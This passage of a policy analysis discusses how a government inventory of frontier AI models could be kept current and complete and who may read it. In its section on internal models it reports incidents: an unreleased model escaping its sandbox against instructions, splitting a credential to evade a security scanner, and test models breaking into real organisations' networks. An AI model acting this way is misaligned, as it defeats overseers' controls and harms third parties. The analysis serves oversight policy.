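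No single renewal interval suits every field. To keep a fast-changing capability entry as accurate as half-yearly renewal keeps an address, a developer would have to refresh it about every five days, and nobody could repeat a serious biology test that often. The size of a particular set of weights never changes, so confirming it twice a year wastes time. Addresses and owners need a check once or twice a year. Lists of versions, tools and hosting companies need an update whenever those details change. Conclusions about capabilities need an update after a change and an expiry date.

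### Filing when something changes

Under event-triggered filing, developers file only when an entry changes. If a developer reported each change within a week, an entry that changed every seven weeks would be out of date about 13% of the time (1 − e^(−1/7)) and would need about seven filings a year. Weekly filing would reduce the time out of date to 7% but would require 52 filings a year.

Event-triggered filing also benefits the inventory's keeper. Suppose an inventory has 48 models, each filing takes a day to check, and a staff member works 220 days a year. Event-triggered filing would produce about 357 filings a year, which fewer than two people could check. Weekly filing would produce almost 2,500 and need more than eleven people. Half-yearly filing would need only half of one person's working year, but the entries would be wrong most of the time.

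The EU's Code goes further for changes a developer makes deliberately. If a change requires a new Model Report, the company must finish the report and the risk assessment behind it before putting the change on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office the report. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can take up to 15 business days longer, as long as it sends an interim report without delay. A three-week delay after each change would leave the entry in the seven-week example out of date about 35% of the time, though the interim report would fill some of the gap.

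New York could move in this direction without a new statute by using DIGIT's rule-making power, set out in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026). DIGIT could require a short notice whenever a large developer gives a frontier model new tools or a higher limit on run-time computing. A list of such events would be much easier to apply than the term "substantially modified".

Under event-triggered filing, unlike calendar filing, the keeper cannot tell whether a company that files nothing for a year had no changes to report or ignored the rule. A half-yearly confirmation, like the one McKernon and colleagues propose, would solve this, and a company with nothing to report could confirm its entry in a few minutes. Confirming a false entry would also be harder to excuse than forgetting to update one.

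The inventory's keeper should record changes outside a developer's control, such as a shared test becoming too easy or an open model catching up with the developer's own, because the developer has no special knowledge of them. When the keeper decides that a test no longer distinguishes between strong models, it can mark every entry that relies on that test at once, instead of waiting for each developer to notice.

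### Expiry dates

An expiry date makes an old conclusion lapse unless somebody confirms it. New York's two-year renewal already works this way for company details. McKernon and colleagues put a similar two-year limit on model families (three years in one of their examples), because a new model of the same size and training compute could by then be far more capable.

A finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability should expire much sooner than a finding that it has one. A model that has guided people through a difficult laboratory step will still be able to do so next year if its weights are unchanged. A model that failed might succeed with better prompts or tools, so a negative finding becomes less reliable over time even though the model stays the same. A positive finding needs review mainly where it depends on a comparison, such as how much the model adds to what people could do without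 it.

When a "no" expires, the keeper should change it to "unknown", because otherwise the expiry date would have no effect. The old result and its date should stay visible so that a developer can't hide a near miss by letting the entry lapse.

The burden of expiry falls mainly on developers, since software can change an entry's status automatically. Suppose a company has ten "no" findings and repeating each test costs $30,000. Six-month expiry would cost it $600,000 a year, and three-month expiry $1.2 million. A company with billions in revenue can afford this, but a university group can't. Expiry also takes skilled testers away from new models to repeat work on old ones. The keeper could reduce this burden by requiring new tests only when a result was close to the threshold. For results far below it, the keeper could accept a short argument that better elicitation would not change the finding.

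### Machine-readable feeds

A feed is a file in a standard format that a developer stores on its own computers and the inventory keeper's software reads automatically. It suits facts that the developer already holds in a database, such as the names, release dates, attached tools and hosting companies of current versions. If the software read the feed daily, an entry that changed every seven weeks would be out of date about 1% of the time.

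Setting up a feed would take some engineering work, and inventory keepers would have to agree on a format so that developers did not need to build a different feed for every government. After that, each update would take almost no work for either side. Small developers could fill in a web form instead.

A feed can only supply evidence that already exists. If a developer released a new version on Tuesday without testing it for help with chemical weapons, the official reading the file on Wednesday would see that the latest test concerned an earlier version. She could then ask the developer what had changed, instead of relying on a result for a model that customers no longer use.

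### Forecasts of the next risk tier

All of these remedies record a change at about the time it happens or afterwards. The EU's Code, by Samwald and colleagues, also requires companies to forecast changes. For each risk with defined tiers, a signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may draw on surveys and forecasts it produces with other companies.

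A forecast could help a keeper decide where to send its testers. If a company thought it had a 50% chance of reaching the next biological tier within six months, the AI Office could arrange outside tests before the model was ready. The keeper could also make that company's "no" findings expire sooner. Forecasting takes a developer little effort, because a company that spends heavily on training presumably has some idea of what it will get. The AI Office has more work, because it must judge forecasts based on tiers that each company defines for itself.

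Forecasts go out of date too. They are part of the company's safety framework, which it must assess at least every 12 months, so a forecast could be almost a year old when somebody reads it. The Model Report partly fills this gap by describing how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and how later versions may differ in their capabilities. The Code reasonably treats all such information as subject to change, but a company that wanted to avoid attention could repeatedly predict that the next tier was far away.

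The keeper could discourage this by storing old forecasts and comparing them with events. If companies made ten forecasts that each gave a 20% chance of reaching a tier by a certain date, and their estimates were sound, about two should come true. Five or more would come true only about 3% of the time if the outcomes were independent. Collecting enough forecasts for this test might take several years, and outcomes at rival companies are rarely independent, because the same advance in training can push several of them over a threshold together.

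## Unreleased models and checking for omissions

Rules for updating entries do not help when a model was never listed. The models most likely to be missing are those a company uses internally but has not released, because many reporting duties begin only when a model reaches customers.

### Models in use before release

Internal deployment means using a model only inside the company that developed it, for real work such as writing software or designing the next model. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) predicted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies would deploy their most advanced models this way first. They wrote the report for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Their argument is largely economic. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a company whose model can do part of their work can speed up its own research, build a better model and repeat the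 process. Selling access would help competitors catch up. The company might therefore release less, and might keep some models to itself for as long as it uses them.

Two disclosures in July 2026 support the first part of the prediction. Companies still sell many of their leading models, so the second part remains a forecast.

In about May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The public did not learn until 20 July, from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), that the same model had caused trouble inside the company. During one test, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system, but the benchmark's instructions were to publish them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain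 it, and published the results on GitHub. In another task, it split an access credential into two pieces so that a security scanner would not recognise it. Several weeks before publishing the post, OpenAI paused the model's use, added monitoring and restored limited access.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) came out ten days later. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The review found that three Anthropic models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. One of the models was unreleased, and Anthropic called it only "an internal research test model". When this model couldn't reach its assigned target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application, then stopped once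 it identified the application as real. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

A register that lists models only from their release would have had no entry for either unreleased model. Other entrants in the same public contest as OpenAI's model found its results on GitHub and reused the method, but a regulator would have had little reason to look there.

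Outsiders can't ask an internal model for help with a pathogen, so the official with the pathogen case can reasonably start with released models. She can't ignore internal models, because an employee could misuse one or a thief could take its weights. An internal model may also be more dangerous than a released one. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that companies often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. In its August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI accepts that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve.

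### What companies must report about internal models

New York and California both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. The bill text from the New York State Senate (2026) excludes cases where the third party's main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company can therefore use a frontier model internally for years without publishing a transparency report on it. Stix and colleagues had examined more than 20 enacted and proposed laws and thought "deploy" could, in most cases, mean more than public or commercial release. The two states chose a narrower meaning and wrote separate rules for internal use.

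Under those rules, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York must agree to any other schedule, while the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule and notify the state.

These summaries are the most regular information that any US authority receives about internal models, but neither law requires them to list the models. A developer could write that it had assessed its internal models and judged the risk low, without revealing how many there were. Kwon and Casper add that regulators do not get the underlying test data and cannot independently check the summary.

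A company that made no assessment could also use the word "any" to argue that it has nothing to send. The argument is weak, because a large developer's published framework must explain how it assesses risk from internal use, and the state can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow its framework. The framework must also cover how the developer reviews its assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", which causes more trouble than the word "any". OpenAI described its staff's use of the long-horizon model as limited, so it could plausibly argue that it didn't need such a review.

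The duty to report critical safety incidents would not clearly have covered either case from July. Most of the definition requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The split credential might qualify. The break-ins by Anthropic's models probably would not, because Anthropic had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet and the models did not deceive it to get out. An unreleased model can therefore break into someone else's network without its developer having to file an incident report in either state.

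The EU's notification duty can begin before release, but it falls on providers, and a company that never sells a model could argue that it isn't a provider. Kwon and Casper respond by citing a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the AI Act. Under this recital, a model counts as on the market if the company builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, which can include the company's own use. Recitals guide judges but don't bind them as articles do, and their argument is untested.

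Even if the notification succeeds, it covers little besides compute, and the Model Report is not due until the model goes on the market. For a purely internal model, the AI Office mainly sees the company's general safety framework and reports of any serious incidents. European officials might therefore know that a model exists without knowing what it can do. American officials receive an account of risk that does not have to name a model.

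DIGIT, the New York office that keeps the register, could fix much of this by using its rule-making power to require each quarterly summary to list every internal model above the compute threshold, with its training compute, the date staff started using it and the tests completed so far. A code name would be enough to identify each model. The list would stay short if it covered only large pre-training runs and their important variants, which would address developers' possible objection that internal models change daily and split into many variants, as Kwon and Casper describe.

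### Correct entries and complete inventories

An inventory is correct if every entry in it is true, and complete if nothing that belongs in it is missing. Suppose a developer files entries for five models, and officials retest all five and find every figure correct. If the developer has a sixth model that only its staff use, the officials could truthfully announce that they had verified every entry, but it would be wrong to conclude that they had verified every model.

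Financial auditors look for false entries by picking items from the accounts and checking for the invoice or goods behind each one. To find missing entries, they start with the invoices and look for each one in the accounts. The keeper of an inventory can likewise check an entry by testing the model it describes, but finding a missing model requires evidence from outside the inventory, perhaps a computing bill or information from an employee.

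If the keeper has a second source of names, it can also estimate how many models are missing. Biologists count fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For an inventory, the calculation would be:

estimated total = (models on file × models found another way) ÷ models on both lists

Suppose developers have filed 40 models. Evaluators and auditors come across 10 models during their work, and 8 of those are on file. The estimated total is 40 × 10 ÷ 8 = 50, so about ten models are missing from the inventory. This calculation assumes that unfiled models are as easy to come across as filed ones. A company that leaves a model out on purpose will probably hide it from them too, so the true total is likely to be higher.

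### The lesson from Iraq

Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that a declaration can be correct without being complete. During the 1980s, regular inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covered only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, and found it in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a weapon. Some of the work had taken place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA had been inspecting.

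The IAEA's board approved a remedy, the Model Additional Protocol, in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must also describe activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work. The IAEA now concludes that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if the protocol is in force there and inspectors have found no sign of anything undeclared. For most other countries, its conclusion covers only declared material. An AI inventory should likewise use two labels, one for entries the keeper has checked and another for developers whose lists the keeper has reason to think are complete.

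The comparison with nuclear material fails once a model exists. Copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so the theft doesn't create a shortfall as taking ten kilograms of uranium from a store would. The copy can be kept on a hard drive in another country, and it gives off nothing a swab could detect. Inspecting a developer's buildings therefore couldn't establish that no other copy exists.

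Checking for omissions works better for training. Making a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and inspectors can count the chips and read the electricity meters.

### A compute balance

Nuclear inspectors add the material that arrives at a site to what was already there, subtract what leaves, and compare the result with what they find. The keeper of an AI inventory could do something similar by comparing the computing a developer's chips could have supplied with the computing needed for the training the developer declared. The arithmetic is the same as for estimating one model's training compute from the hardware used to train it.

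Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second. They run for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, and achieve 40% of their peak:

10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

If the developer declares training runs that add up to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP is unaccounted for, which is enough to train a model just above New York's threshold.

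The gap gives the keeper a reason to ask questions, but it is poor evidence of a hidden model, because the chips also have to run finished models for customers and staff. If 35,000 of them did only this, the other 65,000 would have supplied about 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP, which matches the declaration. The keeper could check this explanation against the developer's sales. At two operations per parameter for each token, the other 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP would produce about 140 trillion tokens from a model with 400 billion parameters, or 1.5 trillion a day. However, chips often achieve a much smaller share of their peak when running a model than when training one, so a keeper who assumed 40% for both could overestimate the number of tokens and suspect an honest developer.

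Uncertainty about the share of peak speed, or utilisation, is just as damaging.

| Utilisation | Supply over 90 days | Left after the declared 2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.9 × 10^26 | Nothing; the declaration exceeds the supply |
| 30% | 2.3 × 10^26 | 0.3 × 10^26 |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^26 |

The gap drops below New York's threshold at a utilisation of about 38.6%, so an error of 1.5 percentage points in the utilisation estimate would change the conclusion. The chip's peak speed also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. The figure of 10^15 is for 16-bit numbers, and an H100 can do roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit ones.

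Rented chips cause the opposite problem, because they wouldn't appear on a list of the chips that the developer owns. About 32,000 H100s rented for the same 90 days would supply another 10^26 FLOP, so the keeper would need records from cloud companies as well. A developer that could wait longer might not need to rent any. By diverting a tenth of its own 100,000 chips, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days, and a tenth of the supply is well within the uncertainty about utilisation. A developer with a million chips would have to divert only 1% to reach the same total in the same time.

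Sampling the cluster's job log would work better, because it doesn't depend on utilisation in the same way. The log shows which job each chip was running at each moment. In the example, a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would take up about 32% of the hours that the chips worked. If an auditor picked ten of those chip-hours at random and asked to see the job behind each one, there would be a 98% chance that at least one came from the hidden run. For a run that used only 1% of the chip-hours, 300 picks would give a 95% chance. A dishonest developer could give the job a misleading name, so the auditor would have to look at the code and the resulting model. The auditor would also have to count the chips to make sure that the log covered all of them.

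Neither method would reliably find a dangerous model that took little compute to train. This cluster could retrain Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens of virology papers in one minute, and ten thousand random picks would have about a 7% chance of finding that training run.

### Inquiries and audits

The other checks differ in what they can find.

| Check | Errors in entries | Missing models |
|---|---|---|
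| Demands for documents | Yes | If officials ask for a full list |
| Tests by the AI Office | Yes | No |
| Independent audits | Yes | If auditors start from computing records |
| Registry of auditors | Only indirectly | Only indirectly |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes | Often, at companies that admit them |
| Whistleblowers | Sometimes | Yes, but unpredictably |
| Cryptographic commitments | Later changes to a filing | No |

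The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office strong powers to correct entries. The office can demand documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself, through an online interface or with access to the source code. Testing is the best way to find out whether a developer has understated what a model can do, but the office can only test models it knows about.

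Kwon and Casper see a circular problem in powers of this kind. Officials can demand information only from companies they know are covered and about systems they know to ask about, but they often lack that knowledge when a model is internal. Their clearest example is a proposed US law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights. Its ban on deployment would apply only when a model left the developer's custody, so a company could use a powerful model internally for years, in breach of the law, without anyone finding out.

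This is convincing for a company that nobody has heard of, but less so for the handful of companies that can afford frontier training. The AI Office can ask such a company to list every model it has trained above 10^25 FLOP, released or not, without knowing any model's name. If the company left one out, the Commission could fine it for giving a false answer. Any inventory could get much of the same benefit by having a senior executive confirm, in a signed statement with each filing, that the company has no other models above the threshold.

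Illinois's independent audits, due from 2028, should find many errors in what companies publish. The auditors would find omitted models only if they could also sample the job log. A registry of auditors, such as California's, can help people check who is qualified to do this work, but it contains no information about models.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to admit them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord agreeing to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

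Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding evaluators because outsiders usually tested a model's final version shortly before release. Such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but it is right about the timing.

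Anthropic has made the most progress. It first named the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, describes the terms. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic has given up the right to block what they publish. It can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, including customer data and details of a model's architecture, but METR can tell the public what sort of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. SecureBio, which has the lowest of three levels of access, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

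Someone with METR's access could easily come across an unlisted model, perhaps in an internal tool or in conversation with staff. Such access is probably the best check for omissions that any developer now has. A keeper could strengthen it by asking METR every quarter whether it knows of a model above the threshold that Anthropic has not filed.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman promised. If he is right, the assessors may see only the models that OpenAI shows them. They could still find errors but would be much less likely to discover a model they had not heard of.

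Evaluators' financial ties to developers are a further difficulty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should do this work at a company where they have other significant business. The conflict of interest is especially serious for omissions, because someone else can later repeat a test if an evaluator overlooks a false result, but nobody else will know there is anything to test if an evaluator keeps quiet about a missing model.

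All these arrangements are voluntary. A company that wanted to hide a model could refuse evaluators access or restrict what they see, although a refusal would be visible.

### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal a model that appears in no document. California's SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the state's attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or has broken the law's transparency rules. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Kwon and Casper point out that New York's Act has no equivalent protections.

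An engineer who runs the computing cluster would be well placed to notice an unlisted model but might not have one of the protected jobs. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees who report violations. The bigger problem is that SB 53 does not require a list of internal models, so leaving one out breaks no rule. An employee who reported the omission would have to show that the model was dangerous or that the company had broken some other duty. Requiring a list would also make it safer for staff to report an omitted model.

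The chance that somebody reports a hidden model depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them independently has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. If 50 people know, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If only five know, it is about 10%.

In practice, people watch what happens to their colleagues. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, this kind of fear affects everyone at once. If it cut each person's chance of reporting from 2% to 0.5%, the chance of at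 least one report from the group of 50 would fall from 64% to 22%.

### Cryptographic commitments

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer prove later what it filed without publishing the filing now. The developer adds a long random number to the file, runs both through a hash function to get a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can work back from the string to the file. If the developer later hands over the file and the random number, anyone can run the same function and check whether the string matches. Changing even one digit in a test score would produce a different string.

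This would stop a developer from quietly rewriting an old entry after an accident. A hash of the weights would also show whether the model an evaluator tested is exactly the one in the entry. That would have helped with the two checkpoints that AISI tested under the name Claude Mythos Preview. The hash would not identify a modified copy, because even slight further training changes it.

A commitment can't reveal a model that the developer left out, because a developer can commit to an incomplete list as easily as to a complete one. It helps only after someone has found the model another way. If an employee exposed a hidden model two years later, the commitment would prevent the developer from claiming that the model had been in its filing all along.

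## Who may read the inventory

A cryptographic commitment can keep a filing secret for years, but the filing can't help the official with the pathogen case unless someone reads it. Few people would object to her reading it, because she works for a government that would keep the inventory. Other readers are more controversial because some of them could misuse what they learn.

| Reader | Most useful fields | What the reader could do with them | Main danger |
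|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Names of models, conclusions about capabilities, dates | Choose products, press companies for answers, notice that a model is missing | Thieves and rivals can read anything the public can |
| Independent researchers | Full test reports, descriptions of training data | Find weak tests and mistakes | Leaks, and ties to the companies |
| Rival developers | New dangerous capabilities, safeguards that failed | Look for the same problem in their own models | Copying and racing |
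| One government | Everything, including unreleased models | Handle emergencies, inspect companies, write better rules | One database holds every company's secrets |
| Several governments | Which models can do a particular thing, and whom to call | Handle a case that crosses a border | Espionage, and racing between states |

### Trade secrets and theft

A company that read a competitor's filing could learn which data sources were worth buying, how the competitor filtered them and how much compute it planned to use for its next model. Publishing the filing would do permanent damage, because the law protects a trade secret only while it stays secret.

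The objection is weak for many of the inventory's fields. Developers already list the names and release dates of models on sale on their websites, and test results reveal little about how to build a model. Data sources and architecture are more sensitive, since knowing them could save a competitor months of experiments, but they lose value as models age. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, an account of how a company trained a model two years ago is unlikely to help a rival much. The keeper could publish such details after a delay, though this would not help any companies that want to hide their sources from copyright holders who might sue.

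Thieves could use an inventory to decide which model weights to steal. Suppose ten companies guard their models equally well, and only one model can help someone make a pathogen. A thief who can't tell the models apart has a 10% chance of choosing that one, and the inventory would raise the chance to 100%. The companies with the strongest chatbots are already well known, so a public summary of their capabilities would add little. RAND had a better reason to leave the names out of its index of biological tools, because few people outside the field have heard of those tools. The most dangerous details to publish would be where each copy of the weights is kept, how it is secured, and anything about unreleased models.

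The inventory would be worth stealing too. If each organisation with a full copy had a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 5% with five such organisations and about 40% with fifty. McKernon and colleagues want their registry to be "pragmatically confidential and secure", which is easier if few organisations hold full copies.

### How information could make a race more dangerous

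The third argument for secrecy is that developers may become less careful when they know how close their rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents this argument in a small mathematical model.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's speed is x − s, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

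A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Here e is the team's enmity, which ranges from 0, where it does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team could do better by changing its own level of safety.

If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

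s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

If the leader took more care than this, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. If each team knows only its own capability, the formula for a race between two teams is:

s = x ÷ (e + 1), up to a maximum of 1

A team that knows it is strong can then afford to be careful, because it will probably win anyway.

Suppose μ is 2 and enmity is 1. Two strong teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8. If neither knows the other's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.95, and the risk of disaster is 5%. If both know, the leader sees that its lead is only 0.1 and chooses a safety level of 0.1, so the risk is 90%. Now suppose the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.2. The leader accepts a 40% risk if it doesn't know its rival's capability, but takes no risk if it knows how far ahead it is.

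Information therefore raises the risk when teams are close in capability and lowers it when they are far apart. The table gives the average risk of disaster over all possible pairs of capabilities, using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. The larger μ is, the more capability matters to the result relative to cutting corners.

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing, even about themselves | Each team knows only itself | Everybody knows everything |
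|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information increases the danger. Much of that conclusion comes from comparing the other cases with one in which developers know nothing, even about their own models, and no access rule could bring that about. Opening an inventory to rivals would at most take developers from knowing only about themselves to knowing about everyone. That change raises the risk from 33% to 42% in the first row, makes no difference in the second, and lowers it from 56% to 42% in the last. The number of teams can matter more. With five teams instead of two in the first row, the risk is about 67% whether or not they know about one another.

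Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. If sharing information halved enmity from 1 to 0.5 when μ is 2, the risk would fall from 33% to 23%, even though every team would then know the others' capabilities. Nobody has shown that a shared inventory would have this effect on AI companies, but a smaller drop in enmity would be enough to cancel the harm from racing.

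### When the result reverses

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They study two states developing a dangerous military technology, and a state's chance of winning depends on its lead after subtracting the cost of safety:

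chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The number m measures how strongly a lead affects who wins the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the case in which m is infinite.

When μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, the result reverses at an m of about 6. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge in races less decisive than this, and riskier in more decisive ones. Luck matters most to states that know they are close. If cutting corners no longer makes victory likely, both quickly become more careful, while states that don't know their rival's position adjust much more slowly. Even when m is above 6, secrecy may not help much. For these values of μ and enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49.5% in a perfectly decisive race with either kind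 of knowledge.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with the Cold War. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. When it discovered the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have slowed this race. The launch of Sputnik instead sped up competition, by showing the United States that a close rival had moved ahead. These examples make both effects plausible, but they were chosen to fit the theory and don't test it. If inventory entries aren't verified, a developer could exaggerate its progress and alarm its rivals, as Khrushchev alarmed the United States.

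It is unclear how lasting an advantage an AI developer gains by being ahead. The lead in general capability changes hands every couple of months, which suggests that a small lead matters little. If models start to speed up their own development, as Stix and colleagues expect, a small lead could become permanent. The evidence so far points to a less lasting advantage, but it comes from before this effect would have been large.

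Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that if the losing side can cause a disaster too, both sides take less care, because each bears the burden of its own caution but shares the benefit. This version probably fits AI better than the basic model does, since July's break-ins involved models from two companies, which shows that more than one competitor can do damage. The added danger arises whatever the competitors know, so it is not an argument for secrecy.

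One of the main reasons to have an inventory is that a regulator could read it and stop a reckless developer, but neither basic model includes such a regulator. The basic models are therefore evidence about what rivals should see, not what officials should see. Rivals can already try one another's released models and read their published scores. They know much less about unreleased models, planned training runs and forecasts of the next dangerous capability, and those are the fields most likely to set off a race if rivals see them.

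### What publishing pollution figures achieved

Supporters of public registers often point to the US Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created it in 1986 to make companies report their releases of certain chemicals every year, without limiting the amounts. The US Environmental Protection Agency, which runs the inventory, reports that releases fell by 54% between 1998 and 2023, while the economy grew by 74% (EPA, 2025).

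The fall is real, but it is poor evidence that publicity works. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a research proposal, notes that the figures cover only facilities that have to report, so they can't show what would have happened without the requirement. Much of the fall came from power stations. According to Door County Pulse's *Toxic Chemical Releases Fell 56 Percent*, coal- and oil-fired utilities produced more than 90% of the national reductions in hydrochloric acid, sulphuric acid and mercury released into the air between 2005 and 2015. The reasons included a move away from coal, new pollution controls and other environmental rules.

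The best evidence comes from differences in how US states used the data. *Information Disclosure Policy* found that states that republished the raw figures reduced the total weight of chemicals released but hardly changed the risk to health, while states that analysed the figures and published refined reports reduced that risk too. A company can improve its total by cutting a heavy chemical that does little harm, and most readers would not notice that a lighter, more toxic one remained. Similarly, the public would struggle to find the dangerous AI model in forty transparency reports spread across ten websites. The keeper should publish a comparison as well as the documents.

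Companies may also move activity to places where they don't have to report it. Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants* (2024) found that, under a separate US programme for greenhouse gases, companies lowered emission rates at plants above the reporting threshold but raised them by 25% to 60% at plants they owned below it. An AI developer could similarly do its most sensitive work with models just under a compute threshold. Requiring a short form for smaller models would make this less attractive.

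*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a law review article, argues that environmental disclosure rules mostly fail. It finds that disclosure works best when it is used in legal action, and that persuasion and market pressure achieve much less. It also argues that disclosure mainly benefits readers who can analyse the data. If that is right, an AI inventory will achieve more by giving detailed fields to people who can act on them than by giving every field to everybody.

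Market pressure could even encourage dangerous capabilities in AI. Bui notes in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* that earlier studies found unusually poor stock returns for heavy polluters. Investors don't want a factory to leak more mercury, but many would be pleased to learn that a company's model was the best in the world at finding software flaws. A developer can also report a lower capability by testing less thoroughly, whereas a factory can't honestly report a lower figure without releasing less.

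### Biological weapons declarations

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, relies on a yearly exchange of reports in which members describe their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks and vaccine factories. The Convention has 189 members, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

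Each state decides whether to make its report public or share it only with other members. The head of the support unit gives the latest figures in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), an automatic transcript of a meeting that August. A record 113 states, about 60% of the members, reported in 2024. By the time of the meeting, 102 had reported in 2025, and 35% of them, or about 36 states, had made their reports public. That is 19% of the membership.

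The number of members that had never sent a report fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025, probably in part because the support unit has trained 1,888 people since 2022. The right to keep a report from the public may also encourage states to report. Nearly two-thirds of reporting states use it, and some might stop reporting if they had to publish.

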